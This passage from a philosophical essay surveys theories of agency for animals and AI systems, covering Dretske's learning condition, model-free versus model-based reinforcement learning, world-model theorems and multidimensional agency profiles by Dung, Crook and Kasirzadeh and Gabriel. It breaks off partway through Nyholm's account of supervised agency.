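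The conditions are easy to meet, perhaps too easy. In a toilet cistern, the position of a float registers the water level, the length of the float's arm sets the target level, and water flows in until the two levels match and the float shuts the valve. Pettit could reply that the cistern copes with too little variation to be an agent, as he says of the sunflower, which copes only with the sun's changing angle. But he relies on intuition to decide how much variation is enough.

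Another remedy is to require that a system's representations be separable from its goals. If an engineer gave Pettit's robot the new goal of knocking bottles over, the robot could use the same information about where the bottles are. By contrast, the float's position can serve only the goal built into the arm and the valve.

A house with a thermostat, a burglar alarm and a lawn sprinkler contains representational and motivational states and acts when they fail to match, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues that accounts of agency based on real internal representations should require some unity of purpose. The house has none, because nothing in it weighs watering the lawn against heating the bedroom.

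### Learning what to do

Fred Dretske made a stronger demand. He defined action as behaviour that thought governs, and he held that an internal state counts as a thought only if the system has learned to use it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action:

1. An internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of the environment.
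2. The system learns to produce this kind of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Seeing one puts its visual system into a certain state. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things, but pecking while in this state brings tasty food, so a connection forms between the state and the pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when the bird sees red pellets, so what the state indicates helps explain why the bird now pecks.

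In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes the circuit. The strip's shape is correlated with the temperature, so the thermostat meets the first condition. But the thermostat learned nothing, and its manufacturer connected the strip to the switch because of this correlation, so the manufacturer made use of what the strip indicates. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, fails for a similar reason. Some state inside it must be correlated with the season, but the plant did not learn to respond to that state.

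Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or design makes the connection. Butlin suggests that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, though he doesn't claim that this fully justifies requiring learning. The requirement has a serious drawback in biology, because it excludes *E. coli* swimming towards sugar, which Barandiaran and colleagues thought was a clear case of agency. The bacterium inherits the connection between its receptors and its flagella, so on Dretske's view its swimming is no more an action than the thermostat's switching is.

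Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet is a neural network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its training was supervised, meaning that after each guess it received the correct label and an algorithm adjusted its connections to reduce the error. Through this training, a pattern of activity in the network comes to cause the output "panda" because it correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it seems to classify pictures without pursuing any goal.

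Butlin compares it with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN learned by reinforcement, which means that it received a reward, in this case the change in the game score, and never the correct move. His argument runs as follows:

1. An agent produces outputs because of what they contribute to later success.
2. Learning can give a system this ability only if it is influenced by how outputs affect later inputs, and if it promotes success over a whole series of steps.
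3. AlexNet's guess about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares each guess with the correct label.
4. DQN's moves change what appears on the screen. It can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a position where it can score heavily.
5. So DQN is an agent, and AlexNet is not.

The argument applies even to systems with narrow domains, such as DQN, which trained separately on each game and lost its ability to play one when it learned another.

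Butlin thinks that a program remains an agent after its designers stop it from learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. Under Kenton and colleagues' intervention test, such a program is not an agent. Butlin's emphasis on history also implies, surprisingly, that a program can behave exactly like an agent without being one. Suppose engineers record how DQN responds to every screen and use supervised learning to train a second network to respond in the same way. Butlin counts only DQN as an agent, because the second network didn't learn from the results of its moves.

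This is hard to accept if the two networks are also identical inside. Their different histories explain how each came to play well, but don't affect how either would respond to a new situation. If we call a system an agent to indicate what to expect of it, we have as much reason to apply the term to the copy as to the original. Butlin can answer that he is interested in which norms apply to a system. On his view, DQN's training gave it a goal of its own, so its moves can succeed or fail by that standard, whereas the copy's training gave it only the function of matching DQN.

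### Stored values and predicted outcomes

A program trained by reinforcement learning can choose good actions in two ways. In model-free control, it relies on values it has learned for the actions themselves, while in model-based control it predicts their outcomes and chooses accordingly.

DQN is model-free and uses a method called Q-learning. Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of how much total reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it changes the estimate in proportion to the error

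R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose a program can go left, to a room with a nut worth 10 points, or right, to a room with a seed worth 6. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 1, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. On its first three visits to the left room, the estimates change like this:

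| Visit | Value of going left | Value of eating the nut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 |

Going left never earns points by itself. It gains value only because it leads to a situation that has already gained value, so credit passes backwards from the nut. After many visits, both estimates approach 10, while the value of going right approaches 6.

The nut then goes bad, and an experimenter repeatedly puts the program straight into the left room until its value for eating the nut has fallen to zero. When she returns it to the start, it still goes left, because it has not gone left since the nut went bad and its value for doing so is still 10. It registers an error of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 only after this move. The error reduces the value of going left to 5, which is less than 6, so the program goes right the next time.

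A model-based program instead records that left leads to the nut and right to the seed. When it returns to the start, it combines this with the nut's new value of zero and goes right at once. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of where actions lead and another of the reward to expect in each state. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the most rewarding sequence.

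Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a similar experiment on rats in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and also received a second kind whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and gave each rat one of the two foods, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made it ill. Some rats thus developed an aversion to the food they had worked for, and others to the second kind. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

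The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others did. Illness alone can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. They must have combined their knowledge of which food the lever produced with their new dislike of that food, which a purely model-free learner could not do.

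In 1982 Adams reported that rats given much more training kept pressing after the same treatment. Their pressing had become a habit, so an animal capable of model-based control does not always use it, even for a task it knows well.

This experiment, known as outcome devaluation, also bears on the functional account. A model-free program's value for going left combines how likely the turn is to lead to food with how good the food is. The rats that pressed less still knew the same things about the lever, but their desire for the food had changed. They therefore had separate states playing the roles of belief and desire.

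In a second paper, Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, claims that systems which search forward through a model can act for reasons, in a modest sense. We can reconstruct the case for this in four steps:

1. To act for a reason, in the modest sense, is to do something because one expects it to lead to an outcome that one favours.
2. A system that searches forward predicts the outcomes of the actions open to it and compares how much reward they would bring.
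3. It acts because of that comparison, and would act differently if its prediction or the value of the outcome changed.
4. So it acts for a reason.

The first step is the questionable one, for reasons that come up again below. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further than Butlin and requires any agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. On that view, an overtrained rat is still an agent, since it keeps this ability even when it acts from habit, but DQN presumably is not.

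AlphaGo Zero is a mixed case. It searches ahead using the rules of Go, which its designers gave it. But it cannot search to the end of most games, so it evaluates the positions it reaches using values it learned while trying to win. If the goal were changed to losing, AlphaGo Zero could still work out which positions its moves would lead to, but it would keep favouring the ones that used to be good until it learned new values. So it would fail much of an outcome-devaluation test despite its planning.

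### Does a capable agent need a model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from constant interaction without any internal representation of the world. If he is right, an agent could become very capable without ever acting for reasons in Butlin's sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that limits this possibility. It rests on the following assumptions:

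- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Its rules don't change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and it always makes the same choice given the same goal and the same history.
- We can give the agent any goal that consists of up to n sub-goals in order, or of a choice between several such sequences.
- For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

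Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that we can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.7 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of up to 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. With a much worse failure rate of 0.9, the error is still at most 0.20 for 101 steps.

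Extracting the model is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a sticky door opens seven times in ten. We give a robot a goal that it achieves if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most k times in ten attempts, or if it presses a green button and the door then opens more than k times. When k is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 0.65, so a perfect robot presses green. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 0.62, so it presses red. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7 without looking inside the robot or at the door.

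Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out, yet the models' average error still fell at about the predicted rate.

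A capable agent may still know nothing about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound is nearly five times the probability itself when n is 101 and δ is 0.1. An automated car could therefore be very good at reaching its destinations without learning how often a mattress falls off the lorry in front.

Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from the choices of a short-sighted agent, meaning one that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its very next step. If such an agent prefers the left door to the right one, we learn at most that the left door is more likely to open. The chances could be 2 per cent and 1 per cent, or 99 per cent and 90 per cent.

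The theorem also doesn't cover most agents with a narrow range of goals. The proof needs a suitable family of goals for each probability, though not every possible goal. We can't tell a Go program to lose by exactly three points or to capture one stone before another, so we can't offer it the bets. It may still have a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, and for a Go program these might all be on the board.

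*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half, and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. For agents that don't randomise, it also shows that goals offering only two alternatives are enough for the result to hold. Cifuentes admits that his result for partly hidden environments is odd, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case, the best strategy for the goals in his proof is to make one informed choice at the start and wander at random afterwards. This works because the agent has unlimited time, and Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if delays were penalised.

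Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in a model. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A look-up table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would contain a model in this sense, although it would never predict anything. So the theorem doesn't completely refute Brooks, because it shows that a general agent must learn how its world works but leaves open whether the agent must consult this knowledge before it acts.

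### Reasons of one's own

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, distinguishes owning one's reasons from owning the mechanism that produces one's behaviour. He thinks that agency in a thin sense requires only owning the mechanism, and that an agent comes to own it by learning. Many people will feel that a program's reasons are not its own, because its designers chose both the reward and the method of learning, but on Räz's view that would not rule out agency in the thin sense.

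His example is a simple learning program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, and the defender has to move to the same place as the attacker to block the attack. At first the arrows mean nothing to the defender, so it responds at random. Each successful block makes the same response to that arrow more likely. As the program learns, control passes gradually to it from its designers. The designers wrote the learning rule, but the connection between arrow and movement depends on what happened in the games.

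An opponent can object, as with derived goals, that the designers made blocking rewarding. The same reply applies, since babies don't choose what they find rewarding either. A more plausible difference between the system and people is that adults can later ask whether what they find rewarding is worth pursuing.

Some philosophers therefore hold that acting for a reason requires being able to reflect on it. The rats in the 1981 experiment responded when the value of a food changed, but they could not ask whether its taste was a good reason to press a lever. Requiring actual reflection before every action would lead to a regress, though, because people also reflect for reasons, so each act of reflection would need another before it. At some point an agent has to act on a consideration without first examining it. Reflection is better understood as an additional capacity that lets an agent revise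 reasons it could already act on. Requiring only the capacity avoids the regress, but we would then need some other argument that a being without it has no reasons at all.

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that intention doesn't require deliberation either. They argue that even model-free programs can act intentionally, and compare them with people acting quickly and from habit. They draw on a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't include planning. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

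The definition gives model-free programs less than Ashton and Franklin suggest. The program that goes left has a value for that turn but no information about what is in the left room. We could say that it goes left with the intention of getting reward. But it cannot go left with the intention of getting the nut, because it has no state that connects the turn with the nut. The model-based program does have such a state, so it can have more specific intentions. (The labels describe how a program was built, however, and Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some programs built without a model develop something like planning anyway.)

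Ashton and Franklin also discuss a stricter requirement from the philosopher Markus Schlosser. He accepts that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the intention is available to consciousness or the agent consciously formed it earlier. Under this requirement, as under Searle's requirement for goals, we would have to settle whether the programs and the rats are conscious before we could say whether they act intentionally.

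A driver on her usual route might change down a gear for a hill while thinking about dinner, and be able to give that reason if asked. Schlosser's condition fits this case well, but so does the functional account, because she registered the slope, wanted to keep her speed and moved her hand as a result. Being conscious of the reason lets her tell her passenger about it, but it had already led her to change gear before anyone asked.

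## Agency measured on several dimensions

Dretske treats learning as decisive for agency, while other philosophers look for a model of outcomes or the ability to reflect on one's reasons. A system can have one of these capacities without the others. So we could record how much of each a system has instead of picking one as the test.

### A scale with a middle step

Longin allows for intermediate kinds of agency but places them on a single scale, where each level has stricter conditions than the one below it. The broad notion of agency, which he thinks every AI system satisfies, is at the bottom, and the narrow notion, which requires intentional action, is at the top. For a middle level he proposes a minimal theory of mind, an idea that Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to explain how young children and apes can track what others believe without fully understanding what a belief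 is.

Suppose a girl watches a man put a banana in a red box. He leaves the room, and someone moves the banana to a blue box. The girl can work out where he will look as follows:

1. His movements were directed at the banana.
2. He has encountered the banana, because it was in his field of view.
3. He registered it in the red box, which means that he linked it to that location.
4. He will act as if it were still there, so he will look in the red box.

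Longin thought in 2020 that few AI systems could work out what others are aiming at. Expert systems apply rules to the problem their designers set, and learning programs extrapolate patterns from data, but neither kind attributes goals to others unless someone designs it to. Some programs keep a record of the world, pursue goals and even cooperate, but do not attribute goals to anything they observe. Longin suggests that such a program might reach the middle level if it also had a component that learned to do so.

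Skill at understanding others is an odd condition for agency. An octopus that lives alone may be very good at getting crabs out of jars without keeping track of what another animal has seen. Longin mentions animal agency as another possible middle level, which would require a body, some form of subjectivity, simple intentional states and the ability to initiate movement. The octopus might well reach that level without a theory of mind, while a program that follows the players in a football video might have a theory of mind but no body. A single scale has to rank one above the other, and either order seems hard to justify.

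### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids this problem by giving each capacity its own scale. An agency profile is a system's scores on all of them. He proposes five dimensions, most of which have a low and a high form:

- **Goal-directedness.** In the low form, a system seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after disturbances, so attributing goals to it helps us predict what it does. Bacteria and chess engines qualify. A pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking. The high form is model-based control.
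- **Autonomy.** A system has the low form if it starts its own behaviour, as animals do and televisions don't. For the high form, it must also rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and be able to acquire goals that no designer intended. Dung's example is a cat, which gains new preferences during its life.
- **Efficacy.** A system has none if a human must carry out whatever it proposes. It has the low form if it acts only in a virtual environment, or if a human supervises and assists it. It has the high form if it acts successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring.
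- **Planning.** The low form is a learned sensitivity to means, such as a program acquires when it learns to give up reward now for more later. The high form is the ability to make coherent plans over long periods.
- **Intentionality.** This is acting for reasons in a demanding sense. The system needs beliefs that it can combine with one another and with different desires, and can revise in the light of new evidence. It must also be able to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

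Dung doesn't describe a clear low form of intentionality, and his minimal examples are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals". Butlin had argued that model-based programs already act for reasons, but Dung counts their ability as goal-directedness. Otherwise, he says, a calculation in the brain that controls a movement might count as acting for a reason, even if the person could neither reflect on it nor experience it. He thinks beliefs and reflection are together sufficient for intentionality, but leaves open whether they are necessary. He leaves consciousness out of all five dimensions because including it would make every claim about agency as hard to settle as claims about consciousness.

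Suppose system A has the scores a₁ to a₅ and system B has the scores b₁ to b₅. Dung's rule for comparing them is that A has more agency than B if

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one i.

A has more agency than B if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Dung states this as a sufficient condition, but it is natural to treat it as necessary too, because he denies that it always makes sense to ask which system has more agency. On that reading, if each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither has more agency overall. The rule needs no weights because it never compares scores on different dimensions, such as planning and efficacy.

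Dung makes goal-directedness a precondition for the other four dimensions, which describe how a system pursues its goals: on its own initiative, with effects on the world, over a long time, or for its own reasons. A robot that chooses all its movements at random could start moving by itself and push furniture around without help. Dung admits that, strictly speaking, this behaviour is autonomous and efficacious. But the robot has no goals, so it has nothing to pursue independently of anyone else. He therefore gives a system without minimal goal-directedness a score of zero on all five dimensions.

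For planning and reasons, this follows from what the words mean, since a plan has to be a plan for something. For autonomy and efficacy, it is a sensible choice about how to measure them, because without it an avalanche would have more efficacy than a Go program.

### Profiles of a recommender, a Go program and a car

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, arrives at a longer list. He collected the properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers associate with agency, and merged overlapping terms until eight dimensions remained:

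- autonomy
- goal-directedness
- reflexivity, or reflecting on one's goals and reasons
- structural coherence, or having parts that work together
- embodiment
- flexibility
- learning
- temporal coherence, or coordinating earlier and later actions.

Some overlap remains. Crook lists unity of purpose, for example, under both goal-directedness and structural coherence.

His main example is a program that recommends videos, trained by reinforcement to keep people watching. It scores high on goal-directedness and structural coherence because training adjusts the whole network towards one measurable objective. It scores fairly well on learning and flexibility, though it needs more examples than an animal would and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks. Its autonomy is low to moderate because it acts only in response to a user. Its temporal coherence is also low to moderate because it can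 plan a series of recommendations but has no lasting memory. It scores very low on reflexivity and embodiment.

Crook draws this profile next to those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot. He calls the values "purely illustrative", and his argument depends on the profile's shape. People recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-started movement, persistent goals and continuity over time. A runner who meets a growling dog sees at once that it has aims of its own, and she may change her route. The recommender shows few of these signs, yet it learns well and adapts to each user. Someone who meant to go to bed early may not notice that it is working against her plan. A single total for agency would hide this mix of low and high scores.

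Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use only four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They score each from 0 to 5, and they want regulators to use the results. Their autonomy scale adapts the one that engineers use for automated driving. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reachable only through people. They give AlphaGo and a Waymo automated car these scores:

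| Dimension | AlphaGo | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games and deal with faults | 4: drives by itself, but may ask for help in unusual situations |
| Efficacy | 1: affects only a simulated board | 4: changes real traffic, often irreversibly |
| Goal complexity | 2: has one goal, which takes a complex series of actions | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules |
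| Generality | 1: plays a single game | 2: handles the related tasks of driving |

The car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four dimensions. One could question AlphaGo's score of 1 for efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it completely masters the game but cannot change the rules, so they count its impact as constrained. If we counted mastery as comprehensive control instead, AlphaGo would score 3 under their method, but the car would still rank above it.

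None of Dung's five dimensions resembles generality. Suppose one program plays only Go, and another has learned fifty board games by the same method and plays each of them equally well. Both plan equally far ahead, act with the same initiative, affect only virtual boards and never reflect on their reasons. They therefore have the same profile on Dung's dimensions, although the second has a much broader domain. Two programs that play only Go can also differ in planning, if one has learned to look further ahead. So breadth and planning can vary independently.

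Dung could reply that even minimal goal-directedness requires seeking a state in many kinds of situation, and that he expects long-term planning to accompany general intelligence. But the game of Go alone provides many different situations. And even if planning and breadth usually occur together, we need separate scores to describe systems in which they don't.

A single score for generality can also mislead, because it doesn't show what a system can do in each domain. It would be more exact to profile the system separately in each domain, as with the robot that pursued the red lamp in only one of its two rooms, and then count the domains in which it plans, learns or acts without help.

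### Which systems we can rank

Dung doesn't assign numbers, but we can use his descriptions to score three of the standard cases. A capacity scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is present in its low form and 2 if in its high form. For generality, 1 means a single task and 2 a group of related tasks. The Go program is AlphaGo Zero after training. The car has nobody at the wheel, but staff monitor it remotely, and we assume that engineers wrote the part that finds a route on the map.

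| Dimension | Bacterium | Go program | Automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1: seeks food and avoids poisons, with no sign that it compares predicted outcomes | 2: compares the positions that its moves would lead to | 2: predicts the traffic and compares possible paths |
| Autonomy | 1: starts its own movements, but inherits nearly all its responses | 1: chooses its own moves, but gains no goals except as means to winning | 1: drives without step-by-step instructions, but engineers fixed what it aims for |
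| Efficacy | 2: swims and feeds without help | 1: changes only a virtual board | 1: moves through real traffic, but people monitor and assist it |
| Planning | 0: inherited its response to sugar and did not learn it as a means | 2: has learned to value positions that pay off many moves later | 1: has learned to anticipate traffic only a few seconds ahead |
| Intentionality | 0: has no beliefs that it can combine and revise | 0: cannot reflect on its reasons | 0: cannot reflect on its reasons |
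| Generality | 2: copes with several related tasks of staying alive | 1: plays one game | 2: handles the related tasks of driving |

Some of these scores are debatable. AlphaGo Zero learned all its strategy on its own, which might earn it a 2 for autonomy. The bacterium's 2 for generality is also a judgement call, because the scale Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use ends with the full range of human cognitive tasks, and a bacterium performs none of those.

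On Dung's five dimensions, the Go program ranks above the car because it plans further ahead and the two are equal on everything else. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, the car ranked higher. If we add generality to Dung's dimensions, we can no longer rank the two, because the car has the broader domain.

We can't rank the bacterium against either machine, whether or not we count generality, because it has more efficacy than they do but less goal-directedness and planning. So once we use all six dimensions, we can't rank any of the three pairs. We can still rank a healthy adult human above all three in agency, and all three above a table, which scores zero.

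Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the car's efficacy 4 out of 5 because it acts directly on the physical world, but by Dung's criterion it has only the low form, because people monitor it. If the company sends its monitoring staff home and the car drives just as well without them, its efficacy by Dung's criterion rises to 2. The car then ranks above the bacterium, scoring at least as high on every dimension and higher on two, although nothing about the car itself has changed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a system's profile depends on how people deploy it, and they recommend reassessing it regularly. That makes sense for a regulator, but a lawyer doesn't seem to become more of an agent when her client stops checking her work.

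Dung's discussion of people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes and use them to communicate, raises the same doubt. Dung concludes that they lack efficacy and so have diminished agency, although they score high on his other dimensions. His ordering rule implies that a person in this condition does not have more agency than a bacterium, because the bacterium has more efficacy. This is very hard to believe. We could avoid this conclusion by giving efficacy less weight than the other dimensions, or by treating efficacy as a measure of what a system's body and circumstances allow it to do rather than of how much of an agent it is.

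### Choosing and weighting the dimensions

To rank every pair, we have to combine the scores. Adding up the scores on Dung's five dimensions gives the bacterium 4, the car 5 and the Go program 6. But if efficacy counts w times as much as each of the other dimensions, the totals are 2 + 2w for the bacterium, 4 + w for the car and 5 + w for the Go program. The bacterium then ranks above the car when w is greater than 2, and above both when w is greater than 3. Adding scores also assumes, without support from Dung's descriptions, that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, and that a step in planning counts as much as a step in autonomy.

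People can weight the dimensions of agency to suit a particular purpose. Someone who writes safety rules, for example, has good reason to care about efficacy, since a system that can act on the world directly can also do damage directly. But efficacy's importance for safety does not make it a large part of agency.

The list of dimensions is also open to dispute. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that it omits self-maintenance, which a bacterium has and both machines lack. Crook does include it, as part of embodiment.

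Dung defends his choice of five dimensions as useful. He wants an account of agency that applies to evolved and manufactured systems alike, whatever their material, and explains things that notions such as intelligence or sentience don't. He also wants it to fit how researchers use the word, give definite answers in most cases and describe differences in detail. These aims support using several dimensions rather than one, but they don't show that the dimensions should be his five. Someone could defend Crook's eight in much the same way.

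The number of dimensions affects how often the ordering rule can rank two systems. If every score were 0, 1 or 2 at random, the rule would rank about 26 per cent of pairs with five dimensions, 17 per cent with six and 8 per cent with eight. In real systems, a high score on one capacity often accompanies high scores on others, so the rule should rank more pairs than this. But adding a dimension can easily remove an existing ranking, and it can create a new one only between systems that were equal on all the other dimensions.

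### Yes, no and how much

One can give a profile of a system's agency and still ask whether the system is an agent. On Dung's account, a system that meets the minimum on none of the dimensions is not an agent. Since the other dimensions presuppose goal-directedness, a system is an agent on this account if and only if it has at least minimal goal-directedness. Crook declines to settle whether AI systems are agents, because his argument about risk relies only on their profiles, but he mentions some goal-directedness as a plausible necessary condition for agency.

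A property can have both a threshold and degrees above it. For example, a person is either in debt or not, and people in debt can owe different amounts. But agency has no threshold as obvious as zero is for debt. Dung takes his threshold from Dennett, so we still have to decide how useful it must be to attribute goals to a system before the system counts as having goals.

Ferreira (2026), of the company Wyrde AI, sets a more demanding threshold in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. Ferreira requires five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a way of using one's commitments to weigh what matters in the present situation. A system is an agent if it has all five at least in part, and it has more agency the more fully it has them. If it lacks any of them, it is not an agent, however capable it is. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments behind it, and it needs a definition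 of having an element "in part". The requirement excludes almost nothing if a fixed limit on how fast a bacterium can swim counts as a constraint, but it may exclude the bacterium altogether if a constraint has to be something the system could break but doesn't.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard seems to leave no room for partial agency among humans. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she holds that people make themselves into agents by choosing on principle. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011) sets out her reasoning. A person can step back from her desires and ask which of them to act on. If she answers by following a principle, the choice is hers. If she simply identifies with whatever impulse moves her, Korsgaard thinks, she is "a mere heap" of impulses and so does not act. This seems to rule out degrees of agency because a person either has a principle or does not.

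Yet Korsgaard also needs to explain how people can act badly, so she compares an agent to a house. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house, and it stops being one only when hardly anything works. Similarly, an action can fall short of the standards for action and still be an action. Her book includes a section called "Degrees of action".

Garnett objects that Korsgaard's argument about the heap provides no middle ground for such degrees. Korsgaard says that some principles unify a person better than others, and unity can come in degrees. But the argument about the heap shows at most that an agent needs some principle, and Garnett replies that Korsgaard needs a further argument to show that this principle must unify the agent. He also doubts that an agent needs a principle at all. In an example from Frankfurt, a mother concludes that she has most reason to give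 her child up for adoption, but when the time comes, she can't bring herself to do it. Her choice expresses who she is, though no principle supports it, and it would be strange to say that she didn't act.

Korsgaard's view is therefore compatible with a threshold that has degrees above it, if Garnett's objections can be answered. She also doesn't reserve action for people who choose on principle. Kohler (2021) explains that, for Korsgaard, instinct makes a hawk see a small rodent as something to chase. The hawk follows this standard without knowing that it is one, and we can judge the hawk's movements by it. Kohler describes the result as "two forms or degrees of autonomy". "Forms" fits better than "degrees", because a hawk isn't trying and failing to choose on principle, whereas a leaking house fails at what its builder was trying to achieve.

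### Partial compared with what?

To call an agent partial, we need some idea of a complete one. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) complains that philosophers usually describe an ideal agent and then try to understand real agents by how far they fall short of it. He thinks we should give up the ideal.

Millgram takes the central feature of agency to be determination, by which he means carrying on with what one has set out to do despite disturbances. If he kicks a ball across a parking lot towards his car, a gust of wind may blow it off course, but if he walks there himself, he allows for the wind and goes round any children in his way. This resembles persistence and plasticity, but Millgram adds that agents must withstand reasons as well as obstacles. For example, a friend of his has decided to keep some time free from work. She has a good reason to give up that time for every task on her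 list, and she exercises her agency partly by keeping it free anyway.

What makes an agent determined in one environment can undermine it in another. Millgram considers three ways of being an agent:

- Someone driven by a fixed goal does well until the goal becomes irrelevant, like a social climber after a revolution has abolished the aristocracy.
- Someone who makes plans and sticks to them does well in a stable society, but planning is useless in a failed state.
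- Someone who does more of whatever makes her feel good can find new goals when the old ones lapse, but she is vulnerable to addictive drugs.

An ideal agent would have to stay determined in every environment, so it would have to change from one of these kinds into another as circumstances required. Millgram argues that we don't understand what such an agent would be. A goal-driven agent carries on because it still has its goal. If it became a different kind of agent, without that goal, we couldn't say what stake it had in the original project, or even whether it was still pursuing that project. He concludes that all agency is bounded, and that we should study its varieties one by one, as early botanists and zoologists studied species.

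If Millgram is right, every agent is bounded, and a Go program's confinement to one domain is an extreme case. His argument casts doubt on Dung's notion of full agency, meaning the highest possible score on every dimension. There may be no longest plan or broadest domain, and a tendency to make long plans will not help someone in a failed state. We can still call the program's agency intermediate if we are comparing it with that of actual adult humans, who are also bounded. Dung's ordering rule is unaffected too, because it only compares one system with another.

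Don Ross's *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) proposes treating simple goal-directed systems such as insects as the typical agents, and counting people as agents only by extension, as we do countries and corporations. *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (Ross 2006) explains why this suits economics, where an agent is anything whose behaviour fits a few requirements of consistency. An insect's preferences hardly change, so we can usually represent the whole insect as one agent throughout its life. A person may set her alarm for six because she wants to go running, then turn it off at six because she wants to sleep. Economists can apply their mathematics to her by treating her as one agent in the evening and another in the morning. Ross thinks people are generally like this, each matching any one economic agent only for short periods.

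Ross's proposal concerns economic agency and doesn't imply that an insect has more agency than a person. An insect can be a more typical economic agent than a person without being more of an agent, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin without being more of a bird. People also change their minds for good reasons, an ability that forms part of Dung's dimension of intentionality.

Still, if we started from insects, we might choose different dimensions. We could reasonably add one for how consistent a system's goals are over time. A Go program always has the goal of winning, so it would score higher on this dimension than a person who sets an alarm and then decides to stay in bed. By Dung's rule, the person would then no longer have more agency than the program. She ranked higher before partly because philosophers chose the dimensions with people in mind.

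## Limited-domain agency under human supervision

According to Dung, human monitoring lowers an automated car's efficacy. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, instead treats supervision as part of what makes the car the kind of agent it is, and uses it to work out who is responsible when the car hits something.

He distinguishes four kinds of agency by what an agent does, starting from Pettit's robot with the bucket. In all four, the agent pursues goals on the basis of representations, at least within a limited domain:

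- **Basic agency** requires nothing more than this, so the robot has it.
- **Principled agency** adds rules about how to pursue the goal. Footballers want the ball in the other team's net, but they may not carry it there.
- **Supervised and deferential agency** adds an authority who watches the agent and can stop it or take control, as a referee can.
- **Responsible agency** requires goals and rules too, along with the ability to understand criticism and to defend one's actions or change them in the light of principles.

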